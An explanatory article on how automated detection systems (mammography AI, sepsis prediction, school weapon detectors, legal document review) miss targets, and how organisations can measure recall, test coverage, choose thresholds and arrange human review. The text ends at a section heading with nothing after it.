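# Human Oversight of AI-Driven Analysis: Checking What Automated Pattern Detection Misses

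## How automated pattern detection misses things, and why the misses stay hidden

Automated pattern detection uses software to search a large body of material for something its users have specified, such as tumours in scans, relevant emails in a lawsuit, fraud in payments, or guns in camera footage. Organisations use it when they have more material than people can review. The software marks what it finds, and people then check what it marked. For example, a radiologist looks at the flagged scans, and a lawyer reads the flagged emails.

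Human oversight usually consists of a person checking the items the system flags. That person may notice when a flagged item is harmless, but this arrangement gives nobody a reason to look for important items the system missed.

### Scores, thresholds and flags

A typical system takes one item at a time, such as a scan, an email or a payment, and scores how strongly it resembles what the users want to find. It flags only the items that score above a threshold, which the vendor or the customer has chosen beforehand, and sends those to a person. The Virginia company Omnilert, for example, sells software that looks for guns in footage from schools' existing cameras. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that the software estimates the likelihood of a threat and sends alerts that reach the threshold to the company's monitoring staff. The staff then pass the alerts they don't dismiss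 to school officials, who decide whether to call the police.

A false flag, or false positive, is a flagged item that does not contain what reviewers are looking for, and a miss, or false negative, is an unflagged item that does. The unflagged items, which lawyers call the null set or the discard pile, include both the misses and the items the system was right to ignore. Reviewers who receive only flagged items cannot tell a miss that scored just under the threshold from an item that scored zero, because they see neither.

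Changing the detection threshold trades misses for false alarms, or the reverse. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in legal work, a threshold set too low gives lawyers most of the relevant documents along with many irrelevant ones, while one set too high selects mostly relevant documents but misses many others. A school district faced the same tradeoff with Evolv's weapon scanners. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which took action against Evolv in 2024 over its advertising, alleged that the scanners had failed to detect a seven-inch knife that someone brought into a school in October 2022 and used to stab a student. After officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate was 50%. Evolv released a more sensitive setting in 2023, but warned that it would still miss some knives and that schools might need more staff to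 run the scanners.

### The basic measures, on one example

Suppose an organisation has 100,000 items, of which 1,000 contain what it is looking for. Its system flags 1,800 items, half of them correctly.

| | Contain what is sought | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Unflagged | 100 | 98,100 | 98,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Prevalence, which lawyers call "richness", is the share of all items that contain the target, here 1,000 of 100,000, or 1%. Recall, which medical studies call sensitivity, is the share of items with the target that the system flagged, 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that contain the target, 900 of 1,800, or 50%. Specificity is the share of items without the target that the system did not flag, 98,100 of 99,000, or 99.1%. The elusion rate is the share of unflagged items that contain the target,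 100 of 98,200, or about 0.1%.

If people review all 1,800 flags perfectly, they reject all 900 false ones, and precision rises from 50% to 100%. Recall stays at 90% because the reviewers never see the 100 misses. Assigning more reviewers, or better ones, to the same 1,800 items doesn't change this. Such a review can't raise recall, but it can lower it if a reviewer rejects a correct flag.

*AI-Supported Digital Microscopy Diagnostics in Primary Health Care Laboratories*, a review of the research, reports a study in which people checked only the targets that an AI tool for reading microscope slides had classified as positive. Specificity rose by 29.5% and sensitivity fell by 0.9%. The review suggests that people might also check borderline negatives, which, unlike checking only positives, could catch targets the AI missed.

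The elusion rate can mislead in a different way. In the example, the system misses a tenth of the relevant items, but a manager may conclude that it misses almost nothing because 98,100 of the 98,200 unflagged items (99.9%) are clean. That percentage is high because relevant items are rare, and 99% of the full 100,000 items were clean before the system did any work. Overall accuracy, the share of items the system handled correctly, is no better a guide. The system makes 1,000 mistakes (900 false flags and 100 misses), so it is 99% accurate, but a system that never flagged anything would also make 1,000 mistakes and have the same accuracy.

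Ahmadia and colleagues warn lawyers against reading elusion as the inverse of recall, since the two have different denominators. Multiplying the elusion rate by the number of unflagged items gives the number of misses, and recall is the number of relevant items found divided by that number plus the misses. In one of their examples, 100,000 of a million documents are relevant, and the review selects 100,000 documents, of which 55,000 are relevant. The elusion rate is only 5%, but 5% of the 900,000 discarded documents is 45,000 missed documents, so recall is 55%. In another example, where only 2% of the documents are relevant, an elusion rate of 0.67% corresponds to a recall of about 67%.

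### Why a miss goes unseen

False flags get plenty of attention. On October 20, 2025, Omnilert's software raised an alert over a student eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Maryland. According to a later lawsuit, it put the probability of a firearm at 90%. Matthews reports that safety officials looked at the images and cancelled the alert within two minutes. The principal, who had seen the original alert, contacted the school's police officer anyway, and four teenagers allege that police then detained them at gunpoint. The review did not prevent the harm, but it quickly established that the flag was false. Maryland's inspector general for education could even quantify the company's filtering, finding that monitoring staff had screened out 96% of the objects the software first flagged.

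Antioch High School in Nashville was running Omnilert's gun detection software in January 2025 when a student shot two others, one fatally. The system raised no alert, so no one had anything to review or cancel before the student fired. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that, according to an Omnilert vice president, the student had not brandished the weapon in view of any camera running the software. If so, the gun never appeared in the footage the system examined. It was therefore not strictly a miss, and a recall figure calculated from that footage would not count it.

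Monitoring staff cannot make up for such gaps. ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, told Undark that the screens in its operations centre stay "absolutely blank" until the software identifies a gun, and that the team sees no live feed from any camera. This removes a useful check, because people and software tend to miss different things. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine the hypothetical case of a tool that finds 95% of the nodules on lung scans where radiologists find 90%. The radiologist, he said, would still detect some of the 5% that the tool missed. That helps only with scans the radiologist reads, and even then the benefit can be reduced by automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated system, including when it flags nothing.

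A miss comes to light when harm follows and somebody traces it back, or when somebody deliberately reviews the unflagged items. Waiting for harm is slow, and it works only where someone tracks outcomes. Breast screening is better placed than most fields. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due, and radiologists can go back to the earlier images to see whether the cancer was already visible. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* did this within a Norwegian screening programme that has nearly complete records of confirmed cancers. *Multi-site observational evaluation of Breast AI™-supported ultrasound risk stratification* found that patients whom the AI rated low-risk seldom had a confirmed cancer, but some of them had no long-term follow-up, so the study could not determine how many cancers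 the rating had missed. In a lawsuit, nothing equivalent to a later diagnosis reveals a relevant email that nobody produced.

In some fields, the error count depends on customers reporting errors. ShotSpotter, which detects gunshots with acoustic sensors, has put its accuracy at 97%, a figure it derives from police department reports. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* explains that information on potential errors, including gunfire the system never detected, relies on clients reporting it. The 97% figure therefore leaves out any shot that the sensors missed and police did not report, and it can be only as reliable as the police's knowledge of where guns were fired.

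People who search without feedback can badly misjudge how well they are doing. Ahmadia and colleagues recall an experiment, published by David Blair and M. E. Maron in 1985, in which experienced legal practitioners used keyword searches on a set of documents they knew well. The practitioners believed they were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they were finding only about 20%.

### How checking only the flags inflates recall

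The same gap affects the statistics, because computing recall requires knowing how many items there were to find. In the example of the 100,000 items, an organisation that verifies only its flags will know of only the 900 real items that the system found, so it can report a recall of 100%.

Checking flagged cases more often than unflagged ones can make a detection system look more sensitive than it is. Statisticians call this verification bias, and it can persist even when some unflagged cases are checked. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes a hypothetical cancer screening programme with 500 patients. Imaging looks abnormal in 100 of them; 75 of these have a biopsy, which confirms disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal images, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 turn out to have the disease. Among biopsied patients, imaging found 50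 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal images had a biopsy, compared with three-quarters of those with abnormal images. If the biopsied patients were typical of their groups, about 67 patients with abnormal images and 50 with normal images had the disease, and the sensitivity was nearer 57%.

*Prevalence and factors associated with adolescent idiopathic scoliosis in Shanghai, China* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a school programme that screened 5,026 students for curvature of the spine, using a physical examination and an AI system that analysed 3D images of the back. The combined procedure flagged 185 students, and X-rays confirmed the condition in 160. Many programmes would have stopped there, but Cao and colleagues also X-rayed a random 300 of the 4,841 students whom the screening had cleared, and found 2 more cases. Counting only the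 confirmed cases, the screening had caught 160 of 162, or 98.8%. But each of the 300 students represented about 16 in the cleared group, so the 2 cases implied roughly 32 in the whole group, which lowered the estimated share of cases caught (the sensitivity) to 83.2%. An estimated 99.3% of the cleared students still did not have the condition. Because the sensitivity estimate depends on only two students, the true figure could be considerably higher or lower, but without those 300 X-rays the programme would have had no evidence of any misses.

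The bias is common where confirmation is expensive or invasive. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of thyroid nodule research, reports that this was the most frequent source of bias in the studies reviewed, because pathologists could generally confirm a diagnosis only for nodules that surgeons had removed.

Misses stay hidden because people check the cases the system flags and not the rest. Checking only the unflagged cases hides false positives instead. To save money, some cancer laboratories do this, running a confirming stain only on tissue that was negative on the first test. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* points out that it is then impossible to identify false positives or estimate specificity or precision.

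### Sorting items and writing summaries

Gun detectors, screening tools and document classifiers all divide a fixed set of items into flagged and unflagged. The unflagged items still exist afterwards, so someone who doubts the system can check a sample of them, even if the whole unflagged set is enormous and tedious to review.

AI systems also summarise patients' records, draft memos on thousands of contracts and report what sets of interviews contained. Misses are harder to find in these documents than in sorting. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of court rules on legal AI, separates two kinds of error in such documents. An error of commission is something wrong in the output, such as an invented citation or a misquoted source, and is equivalent to a false flag in sorting. A reader can look up the citation and find that the case does not exist. An error of omission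 is something missing that the output should contain, such as a binding precedent or a material fact, and is equivalent to a miss in sorting. Nothing in the document points to the gap, and there is no discard pile to search for the missing fact. Williams concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to perform, and that statistical methods such as recall do not apply to a generated document.

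Readers can't tell what a summary has missed from the summary alone, but they can usually check it against the source material. Someone can list what a good summary should contain, then count how many of those items appear, which gives a rough measure of recall. But making the list requires reading the sources, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

The same technology can sort documents or write about them, depending on the task. Ahmadia and colleagues describe lawyers who give a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, a written description of what counts as relevant and have it classify documents one by one. This is sorting, and the lawyers can still sample the rejected documents. If they ask the same model for a memo on what the documents show, they get prose but no set of rejected documents to sample. A tool may also select documents first and then write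 from the selection. A document missed during selection cannot appear in the memo, and the memo will read just as smoothly without it.

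## Finding out beforehand what the system is likely to miss

An organisation can learn a good deal about what a system is likely to miss before relying on it. The easiest check is whether every item arrived and whether the software could read it. This check comes first because a test on readable files gives no information about unreadable ones. The organisation can then test the system on local cases, break down the results by group and by type of target, and choose a threshold.

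### Did the system read everything?

The number of items the organisation holds should equal the number the system scored plus the number it rejected or failed to process, and staff should be able to list every item without a score. Items also get lost in transit. In GEMINI, a UK breast-screening study, some scans never reached the AI and others came back unread. Such items don't belong in the discard pile, since the system never assessed them, but a reviewer will take them for negatives if the software shows them as "no flag".

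Material for a lawsuit often passes through an ordinary search tool before it reaches any AI system, and that tool also misses some content. Microsoft labels items "partially indexed" when its eDiscovery search could not fully process their contents. Common causes are encryption, passwords, unsupported file types and oversized attachments. In most organisations, less than 1% of items are partially indexed, but they can make up nearly 12% of the data by size because large files fail more often. The search may cover only the first 4 MB of a large Excel file.

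The search statistics leave out partially indexed files on SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's document storage services. A lawyer who searches only those services will see an estimate of zero such files, which looks like full coverage. An export also skips unindexed items in any mailbox where the search found nothing, so if someone's only relevant file is encrypted, the reviewers may never see it. Microsoft suggests running a search with no keywords to measure the problem.

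AI review tools add their own limits. aiR Review, a product of the legal software company Relativity, uses a large language model to classify documents. According to Relativity's *Creating an aiR Review project*, a document's extracted text must be between 0.05 and 300 KB, and many documents above 150 KB get an error and no result. The lower limit would exclude a scanned letter that nobody had converted to text. Another Relativity product, which searches breached files for personal information, stops analysing a document at the first error and logs only that error, according to Relativity's *Document flags*. A file that is both the wrong type and too large will therefore fail again after someone converts it, so staff have to rerun corrected files and check the log again.

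It is harder to notice when a tool reads only part of a file and reports no error. Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook* warns that its Gemini Notebook research tool does not import footnotes or comments from Google files and imports only the text of a web page. Lojo's *AI Document Summaries* reports that Google's Gemini programming interface reads only the first sheet of a spreadsheet. The interface processes PDFs as page images but not current Word and PowerPoint files, so charts and layout in those files may be lost. In June 2026, Google's *Document understanding* had said that every format except PDF was treated as plain text. Product behaviour can change within months, so the coverage check needs repeating after updates.

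Lojo recommends trying a tool on a few documents with known answers, including a scanned page, a dense table and an appendix that changes the main conclusion. A tester can also put a distinctive fact in a footnote and another on the third sheet of a workbook, then ask the tool for both.

Medical systems also reject some material. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) evaluated Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The system did not accept low-resolution images, examinations with missing or additional views, or women with breast implants. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second with the AI, except in cases the AI could not process. Their reading counts imply that about 7% of women would still have had two human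 readers.

*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined 242 mammograms in Switzerland from women later diagnosed with interval cancers. The AI could interpret only 119 because the others came from older machines incompatible with it. Researchers often leave such failures out of their reports. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) reviewed seven mammography studies. Only one reported whether the AI had failed to process any images, and in that study it had processed them all.

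### A test on local cases

For the cases the system can read, the organisation needs a test set in which someone established the truth without the system's help. How they did so can greatly change the result. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI on mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016. They checked which women were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, which covers the three years between screenings plus some delay.

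| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Share the AI had flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 876 | 91.3% |
| Before the next screening (interval cancers) | 336 | 25.0% |
| At the next screening | 789 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | 54.1% |

A hospital that tested the AI only on cancers found at the original screening would report a sensitivity of 91%. That test would leave out every cancer the screening programme's own readers had overlooked. With 39 months of follow-up, the AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The AI also raised more false alarms and would have called back 6.5% of women for further tests, compared with the reader's 5.5%.

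In the lower figure, nearly half the cancers count as missed by the AI, but some of them had probably not formed yet or were too small to see. The Norwegian review *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covered 46 interval cancers. In 41% of cases, radiologists who knew where the cancer had appeared still found nothing there that would have justified calling the woman back. Long follow-up allows a fairer comparison between the AI and a reader, but it gives a poor estimate of how many misses anyone could have prevented.

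A test should also check whether the system marked the right place. The AI in the Norwegian review gave 27 of the 46 examinations an intermediate or high risk score, but in 11 of them its strongest mark was in the wrong place. Counting all 27 as successes would have given a detection rate of 59%, but the AI located only 35% of the cancers. A radiologist who investigated the wrong spot might well have cleared the woman.

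When a system reviews documents, the correct answers used to test it usually come from human reviewers. Relativity's *aiR for Review* advises customers to try their instructions on documents that reviewers have already coded, revise the instructions where the system and the reviewers disagree, and then compare the system's results on a somewhat larger set with senior reviewers' decisions. The larger set should consist of new documents, because staff have already adjusted the instructions to fit the old ones. Even then, the test only measures agreement with the reviewers. If the reviewers relied on keyword searches, they may have missed most of the relevant documents, as the lawyers in Blair and Maron's experiment did.

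### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a vendor's figures failing to hold up elsewhere involves a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

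In 2021 outside researchers published a test of the model on their own hospital's patients. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives the results as an AUROC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%. The model missed two of every three patients with sepsis, and about seven of every eight alerts were false. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three studies and found a similar AUROC of 0.65, so the result was not limited to one hospital.

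Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) that the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor contributed to the gap. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. A model that relies on such orders can therefore do well in a test by flagging patients staff have already noticed, without helping much to find those they have missed.

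Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, and it beat the original at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The new version did almost as well when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics or the relevant tests. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 still had the original.

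The new results also leave out some sepsis cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and they excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At the University of Michigan, where the figure was 30%, a sensitivity of 60% among the remaining cases means detecting about 42% of all sepsis cases. The model did not find the excluded patients, though staff may have recognised many of them without help.

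### Results by group and by type of target

High overall recall can hide a category that the system nearly always misses. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 targets in the earlier example are a common type and 50 are a rare one. If the system finds 895 of the common targets and 5 of the rare ones, its recall is still 90%, but it has missed nine-tenths of the rare type. Testers should therefore calculate recall separately for each type of target, and for each group of people, type of machine or source of documents for which recall might differ.

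The difficulty is having enough targets in the test to measure recall precisely. The margin of error on a recall figure is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the recall and n is the number of targets in the test. The formula does not include the total number of items. At a recall of 90%, 150 targets give a margin of about 5 percentage points either way, and 21 targets give about 13.

The study by Kelly and colleagues included 21 cancers among 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity. The AI's sensitivity in this group was 4.8 percentage points lower than the first reader's, a difference of one cancer. They found no systematic disparities by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density, but the study was unlikely to detect one in a group this small. They estimate that a proper test needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Few hospitals could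 assemble that many for each minority they serve, so they would probably have to pool their results. A test report should give the number of targets beside every subgroup figure and mark the result "unknown" where there are too few.

Several studies have looked at which cancers mammography AI misses, and the most consistent finding is that they tend to be smaller. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined cancers on which an AI and human readers had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the readers missed. But the study had only 26 cases, and an apparent difference in calcifications (small calcium deposits that can indicate cancer) could easily have been due to chance. A review by Zeng and colleagues covers older software but includes a much larger Norwegian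 study by Larsen and colleagues. In that study, the 212 cancers the AI missed also tended to be smaller than the 745 it detected.

The AI may also be more likely to miss cancers in dense breast tissue, which can obscure a tumour on a mammogram. Zeng and colleagues describe a Swedish study in which the AI missed seven cancers, six of them in women with dense breasts. In the Swiss study, the AI also gave interval cancers lower scores when the tissue was dense. Nearly all the missed cancers in the Norwegian and Swedish studies were invasive, but so were most of the cancers the AI detected.

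People can't reliably catch these misses, because humans and AI often struggle with the same images. Subelack and colleagues asked three radiologists to re-examine the 119 Swiss mammograms without telling them where the cancers had appeared. The AI gave a score of at least 50 out of 100 to 51% of the cases where the radiologists now saw something suspicious, and to 13% of those where they still saw nothing.

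The overlap is far from complete, however, and a better average can still mean missing cancers that people used to find. In Kelly and colleagues' simulation, a human reader paired with the AI detected 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the two readers had detected, 35 of them high-risk. A programme considering such a change should examine the cancers it would newly miss as well as the net gain, because those cancers may share a feature that readers could be told to look for.

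### Choosing the threshold

A vendor's default threshold reflects someone else's data and view of how bad a miss is. The organisation can choose its own threshold by running the system on its test set and counting the flags and misses at several settings. The invented figures below extend the earlier example of 100,000 items with 1,000 targets. The 1,800 flags in that example correspond to a setting of 60.

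| Threshold | Flags to review | Targets found | Targets missed | Extra flags per extra target found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 900 | 750 | 250 | – |
| 60 | 1,800 | 900 | 100 | 6 |
| 40 | 5,000 | 960 | 40 | 53 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 990 | 10 | 500 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 requires six extra reviews for each additional target found, which almost anyone would accept. Lowering it from 40 to 20 requires 500, which might be worthwhile to find a cancer but absurd to find a duplicate invoice. Whoever is accountable for the misses should choose the threshold, and the choice has to fit the staff available, because a team that can read 5,000 flags can't review 20,000.

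Published error rates can make this choice look easier than it is. Zeng and colleagues combined results for Transpara, a commercial mammography AI that scores examinations up to 10. Raising the threshold from 3 to 9 cut false alarms from 72% to 11% of all examinations and increased misses from 0.02% to 0.12%. Both miss rates look negligible, as elusion rates do, because they are shares of all examinations and very few of the women had cancer. In Larsen and colleagues' study, which used the threshold of 9, the AI missed cancers in 0.17% of examinations, but those misses were 22% of all the cancers.

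The same alert threshold can also miss different shares of cases at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's second model, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than the 40% of cases it missed at 14. All four sites in the study had tuned the model on their own patients, so tuning did not remove the need to choose a threshold locally.

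### When the data change

A threshold that suits last year's data may not suit this year's. New equipment, different patients or a change in how staff record things can alter the scores even though the software stays the same. Engineers call this data shift or distribution shift.

Kelly and colleagues encountered it when they installed Google's AI at 12 London screening sites in late 2023. The AI scored new mammograms without affecting anyone's care. The team had set its thresholds using data from about eight years earlier. After two weeks, the AI was flagging 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers were calling back 3.8% and 5.3%. The team raised the thresholds, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

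The AI still ranked cancers above normal breasts as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both the old and the new data, but a given score no longer meant the same thing. One likely cause was a newer model of mammography machine. In the earlier data, the AI had flagged 10.9% of women scanned on it, against 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor from the same manufacturer. The mix of patients had also changed, and the human readers were calling back fewer women who turned out to be healthy.

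The team reset the thresholds by looking mainly at how many women the AI flagged, because nobody yet knew which of the others would develop cancer. That was a reasonable way to control false alarms, but it could not show how many more cancers the higher thresholds would miss, and the whole trial included only 73 cancers found at screening. Reviewers complain when flags double, but if flags halved, their work would get easier and the extra misses might go unnoticed for years.

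A silent run on current material is therefore worth doing even after a successful test on old cases. It should last long enough to include ordinary variation, which was large from week to week in London. After launch, the organisation can track the number of flags and the distribution of scores by site and machine, and investigate a fall as seriously as a rise.

### Targets nobody thought to include

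Every test described here requires someone to have already recognised the targets. A bank can test a fraud detector on the kinds of fraud already uncovered, but its records list the payments in an undetected scheme as normal. If the detector ignores those payments, the test counts that as correct, and adding more test cases from the same records would not help.

The same thing can happen with written instructions. Suppose a company's employees call bribes "catering", and the lawyers writing the instructions don't know it. They leave the word out, so the reviewers who code the test documents mark the catering emails irrelevant, and so does the AI. The AI and the reviewers agree perfectly, even though both have missed every one of those emails.

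This problem affects breast screening less, because missed cancers usually come to light later. In other fields, the organisation can at least list the kinds of target its test contained and ask investigators or front-line staff what is missing. It can also keep measuring after launch by planting test items and following up outcomes, although planted items can only represent kinds of target that someone has already thought of.

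## Deciding which items a person must read

The threshold settles which items the system flags. The organisation must then decide which items people will read, and what happens when a person and the system disagree. Four arrangements are common:

- People read only what the AI flags.
- People read everything, with the AI's marks visible.
- A person and the AI read everything separately, and either can raise an alarm.
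- People read everything, then the AI rereads what they passed and prompts them to look again at anything suspicious.

### What each arrangement would find

Suppose a person working alone finds 80% of the targets, the AI finds 90%, and their errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to miss a target the AI missed than any other. Out of 1,000 targets, the AI misses 100, and the person would miss 20 of those. If a flag from either one is enough, together they find 980 targets, or 98%. If both must flag a target, they find only 80% of the AI's 900, which is 720, or 72%.

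When people read only the AI's flags, a target is found only if the AI flags it and a person then confirms it. On these figures, the pair finds fewer targets than either would alone. In practice, a person who knows where the AI flagged something will probably confirm more than 80% of the real targets among the flags, but recall still can't exceed the AI's 90%.

When the AI rereads items that a person has passed, recall depends on how the person responds to its flags. In an example with 1,000 targets, the person finds 800 and the AI flags 180 of the 200 missed. Recall is 98% if the person accepts all 180 flags, but 89% if the person dismisses half of them.

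| Arrangement | What people read | Targets found out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People read only the AI's flags | Flagged items | 720 |
| Either alarm counts | Everything | 980 |
| AI rereads what people passed | Everything, then the AI's prompts | 800 to 980 |
| People read everything with marks visible | Everything | Depends on how the marks affect the reading |

No simple formula covers visible marks, because a person who sees them no longer reads the image independently of the AI. A mark can point out a target the person would have overlooked, but it can also draw attention away from the rest of the image.

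Flagging every item that either the person or the AI marks as suspicious also combines their false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of clean items, independently, the pair flags nearly 10%. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of AI in mammography, including a German simulation in which women were called back if either a single radiologist or the AI raised an alarm. That rule could have called back as many as 25% of women, against 13% with two radiologists, without finding more cancers. Most screening programmes avoid this by sending disagreements to arbitration, where one or more further readers make the final decision.

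### Shared blind spots

It is optimistic to assume that the person and the AI miss targets independently, because some targets are faint or partly hidden and so are hard for both to find. If the person also misses 60 of the 100 targets the AI missed, instead of 20, the pair finds 940 targets when an alarm from either one counts. If the person misses all 100, the pair finds 900, the same as the AI alone.

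A test can easily fail to detect this overlap. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, studied 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists and the AI system Transpara read each mammogram separately, and anything that one of them found suspicious went to a consensus meeting. Of the 115 cancers found, the average radiologist had caught 76.5% and the AI 88.7%, while one radiologist plus the AI would have caught 96.5%. If their errors were independent, the pair would have caught 97.3%, so they seem to have missed very few additional cancers because of shared blind spots. Two radiologists together caught 91.3%, compared with the 94.5% expected if their errors were independent, which suggests that a radiologist's misses overlap more with a colleague's than with the AI's.

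But the 115 cancers include only those that at least one of the three readers caught. The count excludes cancers that all three missed, which are the clearest cases of a shared blind spot.

Longer follow-up reveals some of those cancers. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and counted 723 cancers, including those that emerged within 39 months. The first human reader, Google's AI or both flagged 65.4% of them. The sensitivities that Kelly and colleagues found for the first reader (43.7%) and the same AI (54.1%) would combine to about 74% if the errors were independent. The two samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but a lower combined figure is what we would expect if the reader and the AI tended to miss the same cancers.

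Arbitration then removed most of the remaining gain. Warren and colleagues asked 22 readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate the cases that needed it. Sensitivity fell to 49.2%, compared with 48.0% for two human readers after arbitration. The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. In 80 of these women, the cancer was found only after the original screening, so these were the early detections that the AI was supposed to add.

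The arbitrators often had good reason to dismiss the alarm. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of these women. The AI failed to mark the cancer correctly in 36 of them, but in another 24 it marked the cancer and nothing else. Staff may think their programme follows the 98% rule when its arbitrators are in effect applying something closer to the 72% rule. They can check by following up the alarms the arbitrators dismiss.

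Replacing the second reader halved the number of first and second readings but raised the number of arbitrations by 53%. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations more than doubled. Warren and colleagues still estimated a 40% saving in reading time for the women whose scans the AI could process, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

### AITIC: leaving most scans unread

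The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested having no person read the scans that an AI rates as low-risk. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how scans from 31,301 women went through two procedures in parallel. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, an AI system called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 1 to 7 were classed as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help.

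| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Scans nobody read | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found by this strategy only | 24 | 54 |
| Women called back | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy cut the radiologists' readings by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers. The trial's abstract, reproduced in cancer.fr's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), gives a 95% confidence interval of 6.6% to 24.4% for that increase. Callbacks rose by 14.8%, which exceeded the 5% relative increase the researchers had set beforehand as their limit, so the AI strategy failed its test on that measure. Roughly 13% of the women called back had cancer under either strategy, so the additional callbacks were about as likely to find cancer as the rest.

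All 228 cancers found were in the 11,384 scans that radiologists read with the AI's help. The trial doesn't show how much of the increase in detection came from the AI's marks and how much from radiologists having fewer scans to read. If most of it came from the marks, a programme could find most of the extra cancers and still have radiologists read every scan.

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Of the 24 that only standard reading found, 11 were in scans that the AI strategy left unread. The other 13 were in scans that two radiologists had read with AI support and passed.

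The 11 cancers among the 19,917 unread scans were 4% of all the cancers known to the trial. Yet the elusion rate was under 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,800, which looks negligible, as elusion rates usually do.

Nine of the 11 known misses were in tomosynthesis examinations, in which the machine takes images from several angles and builds a layered picture of the breast. Based on the trial's workload figures, the AI strategy left about 9,150 tomosynthesis examinations and 10,760 ordinary mammograms unread. The known misses were therefore about 1 in 1,000 unread tomosynthesis examinations and 1 in 5,400 unread ordinary mammograms. With so few cancers, chance may explain part of the difference. But the AI strategy also barely changed the detection rate in tomosynthesis, so by using it there, the programme would accept most of the known misses and gain only a lower workload.

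The unread scans contained at least 11 cancers and probably more. The researchers learned of these 11 only because the standard readers called the women back. Any cancer in a scan that the AI scored low and both standard readers passed is missing from the table, and OncoDaily notes that the trial's design did not allow an assessment of interval cancers. A programme that adopted the AI strategy alone would have no standard readers, so it would have missed all 11 at screening.

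Lehnen and colleagues' figures suggest that Córdoba was not unusual. They used nearly the same version of Transpara, and 4 of their 115 cancers had scores of 7 or below. Three of those four were triple-negative, an aggressive type. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), a larger German study, found a smaller share. It followed 461,818 women at 12 sites that used an AI system called Vara. Vara tagged 262,055 examinations as normal, but radiologists read them anyway and found 45 cancers, about 1 in 5,800 examinations and 1.6% of all the cancers found. Vara is different software and tagged a smaller share of scans, and some of the radiologists could see the "normal" tag, which may have made them less likely to find cancer.

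### MASAI: at least one reader for every scan

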